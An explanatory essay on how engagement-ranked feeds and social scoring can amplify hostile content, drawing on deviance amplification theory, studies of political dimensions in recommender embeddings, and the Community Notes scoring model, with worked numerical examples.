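# How engagement ranking and social scoring amplify patterns their operators did not choose

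## How a feed ranks posts, and what it means to amplify deviance

A social media feed is a list of posts that software has chosen and ordered for a particular user. The software, called a recommender system, predicts how the user will respond to each available item and uses those predictions to select what to show. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X (formerly Twitter) all depend on recommender systems, as do Amazon, Netflix and Spotify. On social platforms, the predicted response is usually engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time, whatever the user's motive.

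Because these systems learn from behaviour, they can pick up things nobody specified, such as a user's politics or appetite for quarrels. What they show people influences what those people do next, and the systems learn from that behaviour too. Critics of the platforms say this cycle gives hostile or rule-breaking posts more reach than they would otherwise have. In the 1960s, criminologists described a related cycle, which they called deviance amplification, in which the response to deviance produces more of it. Deviance here means conduct that breaks a community's norms or a platform's rules, not conduct that is merely unusual. How well the idea applies to a feed depends a good deal on how that feed works.

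### From a pool of posts to a ranked feed

The large platforms rank posts in more similar ways than people tend to think. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan (2023) pieced together their common design from research papers, company statements and leaked Facebook documents.

A big platform holds billions of posts, too many to score every time somebody opens the app, so the feed first gathers candidates with a quick pass that cuts the pool to a few hundred. This pass can be crude because it only selects posts and does not rank them. Lum and Lazovich (2023), in *The Myth of "The Algorithm"*, stress that the rules at this stage can still greatly affect what users see, since a post that misses the cut never reaches the more precise model that ranks the rest.

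That model estimates how likely this user is to like each candidate, reply to it, share it or watch it to the end. According to Narayanan, it bases these estimates on how similar users engaged with similar posts. Similarity can be based on whom people follow, or on their age, language and location, but behaviour soon outweighs the rest because there is so much more data on it. Narayanan calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, skipping half of the 20-second videos, leaves records on more than half a million of them.

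Many systems compress such records into embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred long, that places a user or a post in a space where closeness represents affinity. Nobody labels the dimensions of this space. Narayanan illustrates an older, related technique with a toy grid of reactions to videos that are funny, informative, or both. Given only the grid, the algorithm recovers these two attributes without labels for them. A latent pattern is a regularity like this, which a model learns and uses although nobody named it or supplied it as an input. Individual predictions are not very good. Users engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts on most platforms, and with a little over 5% on TikTok. In the aggregate, though, the systems are accurate enough to find both what will appeal to millions and what will appeal to a small, receptive niche.

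Next the system has to turn several predictions into a single order. It usually multiplies each predicted engagement by a weight and adds up the results. The sum is the ranking score. Take two invented posts, and let a like be worth 1 point:

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply is worth 10 | Score if a reply is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
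| Post B | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.09 |

With replies at 10 points, post B wins easily. With replies at 1 point, post A comes first. The switch happens where 0.10 + 0.01w equals 0.04 + 0.05w, w being the reply weight, and that gives w = 1.5. Readers have not changed in the least between the two columns, and neither have the posts. Somebody moved a weight. (Facebook adopted a formula of this general shape in 2018, with weights that its engineers set by hand.)

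In public argument, people tend to confuse the two parts of this score, the probabilities and the weights. A model learned to estimate the four probabilities from behaviour, while people chose the weights. If post B draws its replies by insulting people, the model may have learned that pattern unaided, but the insults raise the post's score only because a person gave replies a high weight. Angry and friendly replies also get the same weight of 10.

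Companies accept a measure as blunt as engagement because it gives them a signal for every post. Their real aims, such as revenue or users who are still content in a year, give no signal for one post shown to one person at one moment. Engagement is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for another one, and Narayanan notes that developers know its limits. They have replaced bad proxies before, as when YouTube, which ranked by click-through until 2012, filled with clickbait and switched to expected watch time.

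Re-ranking follows scoring. The scores alone would fill a feed with one or two favourite posters, so further rules spread out authors and topics, keep certain material away from advertisements, and make room for unfamiliar content to test whether the user likes it. Re-ranking also includes demotion, which lowers an item's ranking score without removing the item. Companies demote borderline content, which comes close to breaking their rules but is still allowed. In the example, halving post B's score would leave it at 0.27, still ahead of A. B's score would have to fall by more than 63 per cent for A to rank first. The effect on total reach can also be out of proportion to the size of the demotion. Narayanan simulated a post spreading through a network and lowered the chance that a user would see it. A 10 per cent reduction barely mattered, but a 20 per cent reduction shrank the audience tenfold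 because the post no longer got past the poster's immediate circle. These figures come from a simplified model, but they show why a company cannot easily predict what a given demotion will do.

Finally, the platform logs what the user did and later retrains its models on the log. This creates a feedback loop, in which the system's outputs change the data it later learns from. The log is skewed. It holds no responses to posts the system never showed, and people notice posts at the top more, so engineers have to estimate how much of a click reflects the post and how much its position. It also over-represents quick reactions compared with considered ones. YouTube's researchers explained in 2016 that they trained on completed views rather than thumbs-up votes and surveys because completed views were far more plentiful. Lum and Lazovich add a second feedback path, in which users choose whom to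 follow from what the platform has shown them, and their follow lists feed into the next round of ranking.

Platforms score accounts as well as posts, and outside social media similar calculations produce reputation ratings and the risk scores that some courts consult. Social scoring is rating people by their behaviour or traits in a way that affects how others treat them. These scores are built much like those for posts. Somebody decides what to predict and what to weigh, then combines data on past behaviour into one number that ranks some people above others. The main difference is in the consequences. A post's ranking score concerns one post and one reader at one moment, and a low score can keep the post out of that reader's feed. A person's score can follow them from one decision to the next, and a wrong one may lose them a job or a loan. People who learn they have a score can also respond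 by behaving better or by gaming the measure.

### Amplification compared with what?

Amplification means exposure beyond what an item would have had under a stated baseline. Lum and Lazovich express it as the number of times users view some class of content under the actual system, divided by the number under a reference system, so a value of 2 means twice the exposure. The usual reference is a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first.

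How much a ranking amplifies hostility depends on what the ranked feed is compared with. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 available posts are hostile (2 per cent), and that a ranked feed of 50 posts contains three of them (6 per cent) while a chronological feed of 50 contains two (4 per cent). The ranking amplifies hostility threefold relative to the available posts and 1.5-fold relative to the chronological feed, and both figures are correct.

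Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* that amplification is not a well-defined measure for most recommender systems. Part of their argument is that a feed has limited room, so showing one kind of post always crowds out another. A definition such as "promoting extreme content at the expense of moderate content" therefore covers any extreme post that appears while a milder one was available, and "amplified" just means "shown". Definitions that name a baseline have other problems. If the baseline is the available supply, spammers can lower the measured amplification of their own material by posting more of it. Suppose they add 1,000 hostile posts in the example above, so that 51 per cent of the supply is hostile, and the ranked feed now carries ten hostile posts instead of three. Exposure has more than tripled, but the ratio has fallen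 from 3 to about 0.4.

A chronological baseline makes more sense for Twitter, which began with a chronological feed, than for YouTube, Netflix, Spotify or Amazon, which have no equivalent. Hardly anyone wants a film or a product simply because it is the newest. Stray and colleagues also object that purely chronological feeds suffer from recency bias and spam. Several of them worked for Meta, Google or Spotify, which laws against amplification could hurt, but their argument does not depend on who makes it. Narayanan, who is much more critical of engagement ranking, agrees that reverse-chronological order is itself an algorithm and is not neutral. People can also miss posts in a chronological feed. Before Instagram introduced ranking in 2016, its users missed 70 per cent of the posts in their feeds.

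Lum and Lazovich found a subtler problem with using a chronological feed as the baseline. It draws on the accounts a person follows, and the platform helped to choose those accounts. In their simulation, a hundred artificial accounts each post a random number drawn from the same bell curve, and the posts most relevant to an account are those with numbers nearest its own. The feed ranks posts by relevance but gives a favoured group a fixed bonus. Each account has a 5 per cent chance of following any account whose post it sees. After 50 rounds, the simulation compares the favoured group's exposure under the ranking with its exposure under a chronological feed. When the same bonus had applied throughout, the measured amplification was nil however large the bonus, because the follow lists already reflected the same favouritism. When the earlier rounds had run without the bonus, a large bonus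 gave the group about four times its chronological exposure. Real people do not follow accounts at random, so the simulation cannot estimate how much bias this comparison misses on a real platform. It does show that a platform could favour a group for years and still measure no amplification against a chronological feed.

Researchers still measure amplification, choosing a comparison that suits the question. Studies of Twitter mostly use the chronological feed as the baseline. Others use automated test accounts, which are scripts that record what a platform recommends to a user with a given history, and compare an account that has watched a certain kind of video with one that has not. For content nobody should see at all, Lum and Lazovich would count views instead of calculating a ratio. The objection of Stray and colleagues rules out using the word "amplification" in a statute without a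 baseline. It is a much weaker objection to a ratio reported with its baseline, provided the reader remembers that the ratio measures only the difference between two feeds and omits whatever both inherited.

A high ratio also doesn't establish who is responsible, because posts spread through both recommendation and users' own sharing. Narayanan attributes most of the familiar complaints about platforms to the combination. For example, people on Twitter may be negative and the ranking may also reward negativity, each making the other worse.

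### Deviance amplification before the feed

The idea of a loop that magnifies small differences comes from cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves. The field's standard example was the thermostat, which counteracts any departure from a set temperature. Maruyama (1963), in *The Second Cybernetics*, complained that the field had neglected the opposite case, in which elements influence each other so that a departure grows. He imagined a uniform agricultural plain where one farmer happens to settle. Others follow, someone opens a tool shop, the shop becomes a meeting place, and eventually there is a city. The city is there because this process built on an accidental "initial kick". The first farmer did not plan a city, and a historian who looks for something special about the spot will find nothing.

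Maruyama also gave a rule for telling the two kinds of loop apart, which is to count the links where a rise in one thing lowers the next. An odd number makes the loop counteract change, and an even number, including zero, makes it amplify change. For example, more people in a city produce more garbage, which leads to more bacteria and more disease, and disease lowers the population. This loop has one lowering link, so it counteracts population growth. More people also lead to modernisation, which improves sanitation, and sanitation lowers bacteria and so disease. Since disease lowers the population, this second loop has two lowering links and amplifies growth. Real systems contain loops of both kinds, and the outcome depends on their relative strength.

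None of this concerned wrongdoing. Maruyama himself wrote of patterns that were "deviated (but not necessarily deviant)". The step to crime came with Leslie Wilkins, in *Social Deviance* (1964), and the best-known account of his spiral is the one that Cohen (1972), in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics*, gave in a study of the Mods and Rockers, the youth groups behind a series of disturbances at English seaside resorts between 1964 and 1966. It runs like this:

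1. Someone breaks a norm, or merely dresses oddly, and others decide that this deserves attention and punishment.
2. The punishment isolates the person or group and alienates them from conventional society.
3. They come to see themselves as more deviant and band together with others in the same position.
4. The new group commits more deviance.
5. Conformists respond with further sanctions, and the cycle starts again.

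Cohen treated this as only a possible sequence. He criticised Wilkins for not explaining the links between the steps, and suggested that they hold more often when the group is vulnerable and highly visible. He drew on the sociologist Edwin Lemert, who distinguished an occasional lapse from "secondary deviation", in which people build a role around the label that others have given them. Many people ignore the label, but others begin to act in keeping with it. According to The Open University's summary of Cohen's work, Mods and Rockers tried to live up to their new reputations.

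Cohen takes the key variable in Wilkins's account to be the information people have about deviance. He and Jock Young examined how the mass media supply it. Most people in a modern city never meet the deviants they worry about, and learn of them from news media that have already selected and shaped the story. Young studied drug users in London's Notting Hill in the late 1960s, and McLaughlin (2014), in *See also Young, 1971*, traces his argument. News organisations need stories and the typical case is dull, so they pick the atypical one and present it as a stereotype. The public becomes indignant, the police act on the stereotype, and the drug users gradually come to resemble it. Potential recruits also learn from the coverage how to dress, think and behave. Young called the burst of indignation a moral panic. Garland, in *On the concept of moral panic*, repeats the textbook signs: anxiety,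 hostility to the culprits, wide agreement, exaggeration, and a sudden rise and fall.

By the 1980s, Young had come to think that his colleagues were using "it's just a moral panic" as an excuse to ignore crime that did real damage in working-class districts. His complaint also applies to platforms. A system that amplifies hostility may not be its source, and some people would post abuse however the feed was ordered.

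### What a ranking system could take over

The easiest stage of the spiral to automate is the choice of what deserves attention. An editor in 1965 chose to report an atypical scuffle because it would sell papers. A model trained to predict which posts draw replies can make the same kind of selection without an editor, and readers who see only a group's most provocative posts will get a similarly distorted idea of the group.

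Banding together is nearly as easy, because embeddings already place people with similar behaviour close to one another and account recommendations can show them each other's profiles. In Wilkins's version, outcasts found each other because respectable society had shut them out, but people on a platform may meet without being excluded first.

Sanctions can also be automated, with classifiers flagging posts and the platform then demoting them. Unlike a magistrate's sentence, demotion is often invisible to the person punished. The post still appears in followers' feeds, and reach varies so much anyway that a poor result proves nothing. This matters for the theory because people who do not know they have been labelled can hardly build an identity on the label. However, Narayanan notes that users also wrongly conclude that a platform has suppressed them, and a mistaken grievance might affect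 their self-image as much as a justified one. The change in self-image happens in people rather than in the ranking system, and it does not always happen.

Wood (2017), in *Antisocial media and algorithmic deviancy amplification*, made an early attempt to apply deviancy amplification theory to social media. He looked at Facebook pages that collect footage of street fights and argued that personalisation could reinforce harmful attitudes to violence by showing viewers more of what they seemed to like. He inferred this possibility from how the site works and did not measure whether attitudes changed.

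Supply and appetite drive Wood's loop, whereas punishment drives Wilkins's spiral. Engagement ranking combines the two, because a reply condemning a hostile post raises the post's score as much as a reply applauding it. In the 1960s, public disapproval had to pass through newspapers, police and courts before it produced more deviance. When a feed gives replies a high weight, disapproving replies directly help spread the post.

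Suppose hostile posts draw replies, replies raise the ranking score, a higher score brings exposure, and exposure encourages more hostile posts. None of these links is a lowering link, so by Maruyama's rule the loop amplifies hostility. Now suppose the platform demotes hostile posts, which lowers their exposure. If less exposure discourages the posters, the loop has one lowering link and counteracts hostility, as the platform intends. But if people who lose their audience respond with more hostility, the loop has a second lowering link and amplifies hostility again. This last case is the spiral Wilkins described, with a classifier in place of the police. The diagram does not show whether people who lose reach will post less or post worse.

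## Evidence from inside models: patterns learned without being specified

Some of the unlabelled dimensions of an embedding follow divisions that people would recognise, such as left and right in politics. Researchers have found this in a model they trained themselves and in a reconstruction of the model behind X's account suggestions. A table small enough to check by hand shows most of how this happens.

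### Two camps in a table of follows

Matrix factorisation is one of the simplest ways to compute an embedding. It starts from a table with a row for each user and a column for each item, and finds a short list of numbers for every user and every item. To predict an entry, the system multiplies the user's numbers by the item's numbers, pair by pair, and adds the products. Training adjusts the numbers to bring these sums, called inner products, as close as possible to the table's entries.

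In this invented table, a 1 means that the user follows the account:

| | Account 1 | Account 2 | Account 3 | Account 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| User B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| User C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| User D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Two numbers per user and two per account are enough to reproduce exactly which users follow which accounts. On the first dimension, popularity, the accounts have the values (1, 2, 2, 1). These are proportional to their follower counts, since accounts 2 and 3 have four followers each and accounts 1 and 4 have two. On the second dimension, camp, the accounts have the values (1, 0, 0, −1), so accounts 1 and 4 have opposite signs and the accounts that everybody follows have zero. All four users have 0.5 on popularity. On camp, A and B have 0.5, while C and D have −0.5. The prediction for A and account 1 is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, and for A and account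 4 it is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.

Nobody specified that there were camps, or what they disagree about. The arithmetic would be the same whether accounts 1 and 4 belonged to rival politicians or rival football clubs. An engineer who trains the model only for accuracy still gets the camp dimension, because predictions are worse without it. Every user would then get the same row, (0.5, 1, 1, 0.5), which is off by a half on accounts 1 and 4.

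A fifth user now joins and follows only account 1. The best fit to that follow gives the newcomer 0.1 for popularity and 0.5 for camp, so the model predicts 0.2 for accounts 2 and 3 and −0.4 for account 4. Without the camp dimension, account 4 would get 0.1. Account 4 has dropped to the bottom of the newcomer's list because of what A and B did, although the newcomer has expressed no opinion of it.

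Researchers were deliberately exploiting this property more than a decade ago. *Recommending with an Agenda* (Bhagat, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2013) describes a recommender that learns from users who disclose a trait, such as their gender or politics, and then infers it from the ratings of users who keep it private. The recommender chooses which items to ask about so that it can infer the trait quickly. Members of the group had already predicted gender from film ratings with about 80 per cent accuracy. The paper also cites work by Kosinski and colleagues that predicted political views, sexual orientation and drug use from Facebook likes. *Encoded but Exposed* (2026), a study of privacy in recommender systems, uses the term "overlearning" for models' general tendency to encode information beyond their training objective, and cites later evidence that recommender embeddings leak private attributes.

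The 2013 work, though, chose the trait in advance and trained a classifier to find it. That proves the information is in the behaviour, but to find out whether an ordinary recommender arranges people by their politics when nobody designed it to, someone has to look inside one.

### Politics recovered from shared links

Because platforms keep their models secret, Faverjon, Cointet and Ramaciotti (2026) trained their own in *How do recommender systems learn political opinions?*. They took up to 3,200 of the most recent posts from each of nearly 40,000 French Twitter users and kept only the web domains that people linked to, about 426,000 domains in more than 23 million posts. The model received no text, follow lists or personal details. They chose matrix factorisation because Netflix has used it for videos and Twitter for advertisements.

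The most accurate version had 12 dimensions. In data held back from training, about 35 per cent of the ten domains it ranked highest for a user were ones the user had shared. Random guessing would have got about one in ten thousand right.

To interpret the dimensions, the researchers compared them with separate estimates of each user's political position, on a scale from 0 (far left) to 10 (far right). These estimates were based on the members of parliament each user followed and calibrated with an expert survey of party positions. The researchers then computed an "attribution factor" for each dimension. For each political position, they took the average location along the dimension of users who held that position and measured its distance from the average for all users, in standard deviations. The attribution factor is the average of these distances over the whole political scale. A dimension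 unrelated to politics would score close to zero.

Two of the 12 dimensions stood out, with factors of 0.94 and 0.59, while no dimension scored above 0.16 for age or 0.14 for gender. One tracks the left and the other the right. The paper links the 0.59 dimension to the left in its running text but to the right in a figure caption. The caption must be correct, because the paper also compares the dimensions with an independent classification of French media outlets. In that comparison, "Identitarian" and "Right-Wing" outlets stand out on the 0.59 dimension, and "Left-Wing" outlets stand out by a wide margin on the 0.94 dimension. The model therefore captured the left more sharply than the right.

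Left and right probably got a dimension each, instead of opposite ends of one, because the researchers used a version of matrix factorisation that allows no negative numbers. In the table of follows, that restriction rules out the camp dimension (1, 0, 0, −1). The only exact solution with two dimensions, apart from rescaling, is then (1, 1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 1), which gives each camp its own dimension. The form a latent pattern takes therefore depends partly on a technical choice, and an auditor who looked only for a single left-right axis could miss the pattern.

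A strength of the design is that the input was links while the political scores came from follows, so the match between them cannot come from counting the same data twice. The sample is less typical, because everyone in it followed politicians, and people who mostly share recipes would presumably leave a fainter political trace. The two dimensions also reflect traits other than politics, with attribution factors of 0.45 for language and 0.4 for an interest in ecology. The study does not show that politics causes anybody's position in the embedding, since anything that leads people to share certain sites could produce it. The cause hardly matters to someone reading a feed, because the recommendations sort people along political lines either way.

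### A reconstruction of X's suggestions

Results from a home-made model don't establish whether a working platform does the same. *Recommender system in X inadvertently profiles ideological positions of users* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2026) uses data from 682 volunteers in France who installed a browser plug-in that recorded the accounts X suggested under "Who to follow". The plug-in collected more than 2.5 million suggestions between January 2023 and May 2024.

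X does not release the embedding behind these suggestions, but its engineers have published the general design, which has 256 dimensions and measures affinity with an inner product. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti reconstructed an embedding for 26,509 accounts by searching for the positions in a 256-dimensional space that would best reproduce the suggestions they had seen and the network of who follows whom. For each attribute, they then looked for the direction in that space along which users' positions correlate most strongly with it. The correlation was 0.887 for left-right position, 0.863 for hostility to elites and institutions, 0.562 for age and 0.384 for gender.

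There are several reasons to treat the 0.887 correlation with caution, but overfitting is not a serious worry. A search with 256 adjustable coefficients will find some correlation in any data, but when the researchers shuffled the political scores among users, the best correlation stayed below about 0.19 in 99 per cent of cases.

The embedding is only a rough approximation of X's model. Given one account that X suggested and one that it did not, the embedding ranks the suggested account higher about 70 per cent of the time (an AUC of 0.700, where 0.5 is chance). The volunteers also tended to be left-leaning men over 35. Refitting the embedding to the suggestions seen by only the men, only the over-35s or only the left-leaning volunteers moved users' positions a good deal.

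A harder problem is that the political scores and the reconstructed embedding both use data on whom people follow. The scores, available for only 8,249 of the accounts, are based on which members of parliament a person follows. Follows also carried about 37 per cent of the weight in the fit that produced the embedding. Some of the correlation must come from this overlap.

This overlap probably undermines the exact figure more than the conclusion. X says it trains on follows, along with reposts, replies and clicks, so the real embedding has access to the same political signal. The researchers also compared the language of users at the two ends of the direction, including many who had no political score, and found words and hashtags that fitted the labels. The link-sharing model does not have this overlap and gave a similar result. Still, 0.887 is not a measurement of X's own system.

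Bouchaud and Ramaciotti call the profiling inadvertent because politics was not part of the published design. They could not observe anyone's intentions at X, but the table of follows shows why such profiling doesn't require intent. Whether X's feed changes anybody's politics is a separate question that takes an experiment to answer. Neither French study tested whether a recommender also learns which users like hostile posts. If people who enjoy quarrels click on different things from people who avoid them, the same arithmetic should separate those groups too, but this is an inference from the mechanism.

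### Taking a learned attribute out

If politics lies along a direction in the embedding, an operator can try to remove it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did so in their reconstruction, with a method adapted from work on gender stereotypes in language models:

1. Find the direction along which users' positions correlate most strongly with their left-right scores.
2. Subtract from every user's position the part that lies along that direction. The space now has 255 dimensions instead of 256.
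3. Search what remains for the direction that now correlates most strongly with left-right scores.
4. Repeat until the best remaining correlation is no larger than chance would produce.

One round of subtraction is not enough because several directions carry the same information. Suppose two coordinates record politics equally strongly, but one has three times the noise of the other (measured as variance). The best direction then combines three parts of the clean coordinate with one part of the noisy one. The direction at right angles to it is one part of the clean coordinate minus three parts of the noisy one, in which politics has a weight of 1 − 3 = −2. The first subtraction leaves that combination untouched, so the next search will find it.

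After the last round, the researchers computed 50 suggestions for each user from the cleaned embedding and compared them with suggestions from the original. The political spread of the suggested accounts rose by 0.477 standard deviations (Cohen's d), a moderate effect. The mix of topics those accounts posted about hardly changed (a similarity of 0.948, where 1 means identical). Removing left-right position changed the suggestions more than removing any other attribute the researchers tried. The ranking therefore depended on left-right position, at least in the reconstruction. Extracting the trait with a classifier would not have shown this, because a classifier can sometimes extract a trait that barely affects the ranking.

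It is less clear how much the removal worsens the suggestions. On suggestions held out from the fit, the cleaned embedding was 20.6 per cent less informative about which accounts X had actually suggested. This could mean that the removal discards much of what makes a suggestion appealing, or only that X's suggestions are political and the cleaned ones are not. No user saw the new suggestions, so it is unknown how many people would have followed them. Similarity of topics is weak evidence that they would have, since a socialist and a nationalist can post about pensions equally often.

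Faverjon and colleagues tried something similar and got the opposite effect on diversity. They gradually shrank the two political dimensions of their model to nothing. Users on both sides then received fewer partisan outlets, but the same handful of large mainstream ones replaced them, so each person's recommendations became less politically varied. The table of follows behaves the same way, since without the camp dimension everyone is left with the popular accounts. The loss of accuracy ranged from 0.02 for right-leaning users to 0.11 for the far left. The paper describes this loss as marginal, but 0.11 is not small compared with an overall accuracy of 0.35.

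The studies recommend different things and removed the attribute in different ways, so it is hard to say which difference reversed the result. Popularity is a plausible explanation, since the most shared domains in France are centrist news sites, whereas accounts that resemble a user in everything except politics may fall anywhere on the political spectrum. Either way, an operator could not assume that removing politics from a model would give people more varied content.

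A more basic limit is that step 1 needs left-right scores for at least some users to correlate positions with. France has expert surveys of its parties and a well-tested way to place people who follow politicians. There is no comparable list of users who are drawn to humiliating videos, or who are vulnerable to a particular kind of scam. If the embedding contains such a pattern and nobody at the company has thought of it, nobody will run step 1 for it. Engineers can examine unlabelled dimensions one at a time and guess what the items at each end have in common. This is feasible with 12 dimensions but much harder with 256, especially because a model's axes can usually be rotated without changing its predictions, so a single coordinate need not correspond to anything a person would name. The method also removes only information that a straight line through the space can capture. That is adequate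 for a system that ranks by inner products, but a more complex downstream model might recover what remains.

A platform can now find out whether its embedding sorts people by party and decide what to do about it, so ignorance is no longer much of an excuse. To remove politics from its model, however, a company must first collect or estimate the political opinions of several thousand users, and European data protection law restricts the processing of such data.

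### Removing viewpoint without measuring it

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, is designed to discount people's politics without scoring them in advance. Volunteers write short notes correcting or adding context to posts, and other volunteers rate those notes. X displays a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. It uses matrix factorisation to work out who usually disagrees from the ratings alone.

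Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, set out the core of the scoring. A rating counts as 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The model predicts each one as

rating = μ + h + i + f × g

where μ is a constant for the whole system, h is the rater's general leniency, i is the note's helpfulness, and f and g are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. If rater and note are on the same side, f × g is positive and raises the prediction. If they are on opposite sides, it lowers it. X displays the note when i reaches 0.40 and classes it as "not helpful" when i falls below −0.05. (The working system adds further filters and models to this core.)

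In an invented case, μ = 0.5, raters don't differ in leniency, and their viewpoints are −1 on the left and +1 on the right. If left-wing raters all give a partisan note 1 and right-wing raters all give it 0, the model can fit the ratings perfectly with g = −0.5 and i = 0, so the note stays hidden. This would be true even if left-wing raters outnumbered the others nine to one, which would give the note an average rating of 0.9. If both sides give a note 1, the ratings don't vary with viewpoint, so the model has to set i at 0.5, which is enough for the note to be displayed.

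Training also penalises large numbers, to keep a handful of ratings from having too much influence on the model. According to *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026), the penalty on i and h is five times as heavy as the penalty on the viewpoints. As a result, the model attributes a rating to helpfulness only when shared viewpoint can't explain it.

An ordinary recommender uses the product f × g to give people what suits them, whereas Community Notes estimates it in order to set it aside. This avoids the problem in step 1, because the operator doesn't have to name the division it wants to discount. Even so, *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) cites a study of 13 countries in which X's axis lined up with left and right.

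However, the method discounts only as many divisions as the model has axes, and X's model has one. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the model to 212.9 million public ratings, allowing more axes. A second axis cut the error on ratings held back from training by 6 per cent, and a third barely helped. Prediction was the right test here, because when they scrambled the ratings, a second axis still accounted for about half of the variation in note positions but predicted nothing. The size of a learned dimension is therefore no evidence that it means anything.

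They interpret the new axis as trust in institutions, because notes about COVID and Ukraine lie furthest out on it. They then estimated raters' positions without any notes on those two topics. The positions still predicted how the same people rated COVID and Ukraine notes, and for both topics the new axis helped more than the first. This shows that the new axis captures a viewpoint that carries over from one subject to another. It doesn't prove that the viewpoint is trust in institutions, though both French studies also found a dimension of hostility to elites.

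The missing axis is associated with large differences in which notes readers see. Andreou and Sirivianos looked at notes with at least 100 ratings that hardly divided people politically. X published 71.5 per cent of those that also hardly divided people on the second axis, and 11.7 per cent of those that divided them most. Adding the axis would not by itself get the unpublished notes published, because their helpfulness scores are low in both versions of the model, and some of them may simply be worse. But a model with a single axis records a note that divides people on the second axis as having little appeal, and does not record that people at one end of that axis like it.

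*Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?* (Gamba, Ha and colleagues, 2026) identifies a problem that more axes would not solve. Ratings alone cannot separate a note's quality from its viewpoint, because they do not show which viewpoint is neutral. The paper's example has three reviewers and two notes, one leaning left (viewpoint −1) and one leaning right (+1). Each rating is the note's quality plus the product of the note's and reviewer's viewpoints, and for simplicity it can take any value.

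| | Rating of left-leaning note | Rating of right-leaning note | Reviewer's viewpoint, version 1 | Reviewer's viewpoint, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | 1.3 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Reviewer 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | −1 |
| Reviewer 3 | −1.2 | 2.6 | 2 | 1 |
| **Quality of the note, version 1** | 0.8 | 0.6 | | |
| **Quality of the note, version 2** | −0.2 | 1.6 | | |

In version 1, the second reviewer is neutral and the left-leaning note is better. In version 2, every reviewer has moved one unit to the left, none is exactly neutral, and the right-leaning note is much better. Both versions produce the same six ratings. The first reviewer's rating of the left-leaning note, for example, is 0.8 + (−0.5)(−1) = 1.3 in version 1 and −0.2 + (−1.5)(−1) = 1.3 in version 2. For any two notes with different viewpoints, a similar shift can reverse which note is better without changing the ratings,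 so no method that uses only the ratings can determine which is better.

In the model of Gamba and colleagues, the neutral point that Community Notes uses still depends on the penalty on large numbers. The penalty on reviewers' viewpoints is smallest when those viewpoints centre on zero, which pulls the neutral point towards the average reviewer. The penalty on quality scores pulls it back. Under the paper's assumptions, the neutral point ends up between true neutrality and the average reviewer, and it is correct only if the average reviewer is neutral. In the example, the average reviewer is at 0.5. With equal penalties, the neutral point moves to about 0.26, which gives the left-leaning note a quality of 0.54 and the right-leaning note 0.86. The third reviewer's extreme position has reversed the order of the two notes.

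They tested this on simulated ratings of 100 notes by 101 reviewers. With a balanced pool, the method's ten top-ranked notes had almost the highest possible total quality. With the average reviewer two units from neutral, their total quality was about a fifth below the maximum. The simulations used equal penalties, whereas Community Notes puts the heavier penalty on helpfulness, so the drift there may well be smaller. This is hard to check because real notes have no agreed measure of quality, and a sceptic could add that the argument relies heavily on the idea of "true quality". The proof that identical ratings support opposite rankings does not depend on the simulations, though.

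X could set the neutral point using information from outside the ratings. Gamba and colleagues suggest using notes that experts have already judged, or signs of quality such as whether a note cites its sources. They also suggest requiring high approval from each side separately. Using experts' judgements would make the experts' viewpoint the neutral one, so someone at the company would have to choose the experts. At present, the neutral point depends on who volunteers and how large the engineers make each penalty.

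Volunteers also react to the scoring. In September 2022 the platform began scoring contributors on whether their ratings agreed with a note's eventual verdict, and newcomers needed a minimum score before they could write notes. Alimohammadi and colleagues compared the months before and after. The share of raters in the smaller camp fell from 41.6 to 36.2 per cent. New arrivals might account for that, so they also followed 1,202 people who were active in both periods. Among these people, the correlation between their ratings and how closely their viewpoints matched the notes' fell from 0.792 to 0.525. Alimohammadi and colleagues think people in the minority started voting for the verdict they expected to win. The timing fits, but Twitter also changed owners that October, and there was no comparison group without the new rule. If they are right, the scoring led some raters to hide the disagreement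 that the model needs in order to find its viewpoint axis.

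## Mathematical models and simulations of feedback loops

The ratings behind Community Notes are public, but outsiders can rarely observe a feedback loop in an ordinary feed because they can't see the model or its log. They can still describe a loop mathematically or simulate it to learn what it would do under given assumptions, though a real platform may not meet those assumptions.

### A small advantage, compounded

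Suppose borderline posts get 1 per cent of all exposure and draw r times as much engagement per view as other posts, and that exposure in each round is proportional to engagement in the previous one. The ratio of borderline to other exposure starts at 1 to 99, becomes r to 99 after one round, and reaches rⁿ to 99 after n rounds.

With r = 1.2, borderline posts have about 6 per cent of exposure after 10 rounds and 49 per cent after 25. Nobody's taste has changed along the way. (Facebook has reported that its own borderline content has an advantage of this kind.)

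The size of r depends partly on how the operator weights clicks and replies. Suppose 100 views bring 10 clicks to either kind of post, but one reply to an ordinary post and three to a borderline one. If a reply counts as much as a click, r is 13/11, or about 1.18, and borderline posts fill more than half the feed after 28 rounds. If a reply counts as much as ten clicks, r is 40/20, or 2, and this takes seven rounds.

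Demotion works against r. A 20 per cent cut in exposure turns 1.2 into 0.96, so the odds shrink every round. But a platform can demote only the posts that its detector recognises:

| Round | No demotion | 20% demotion, all borderline posts detected | 20% demotion, one in five missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 5.9% | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| 25 | 49% | 0.4% | 16% |

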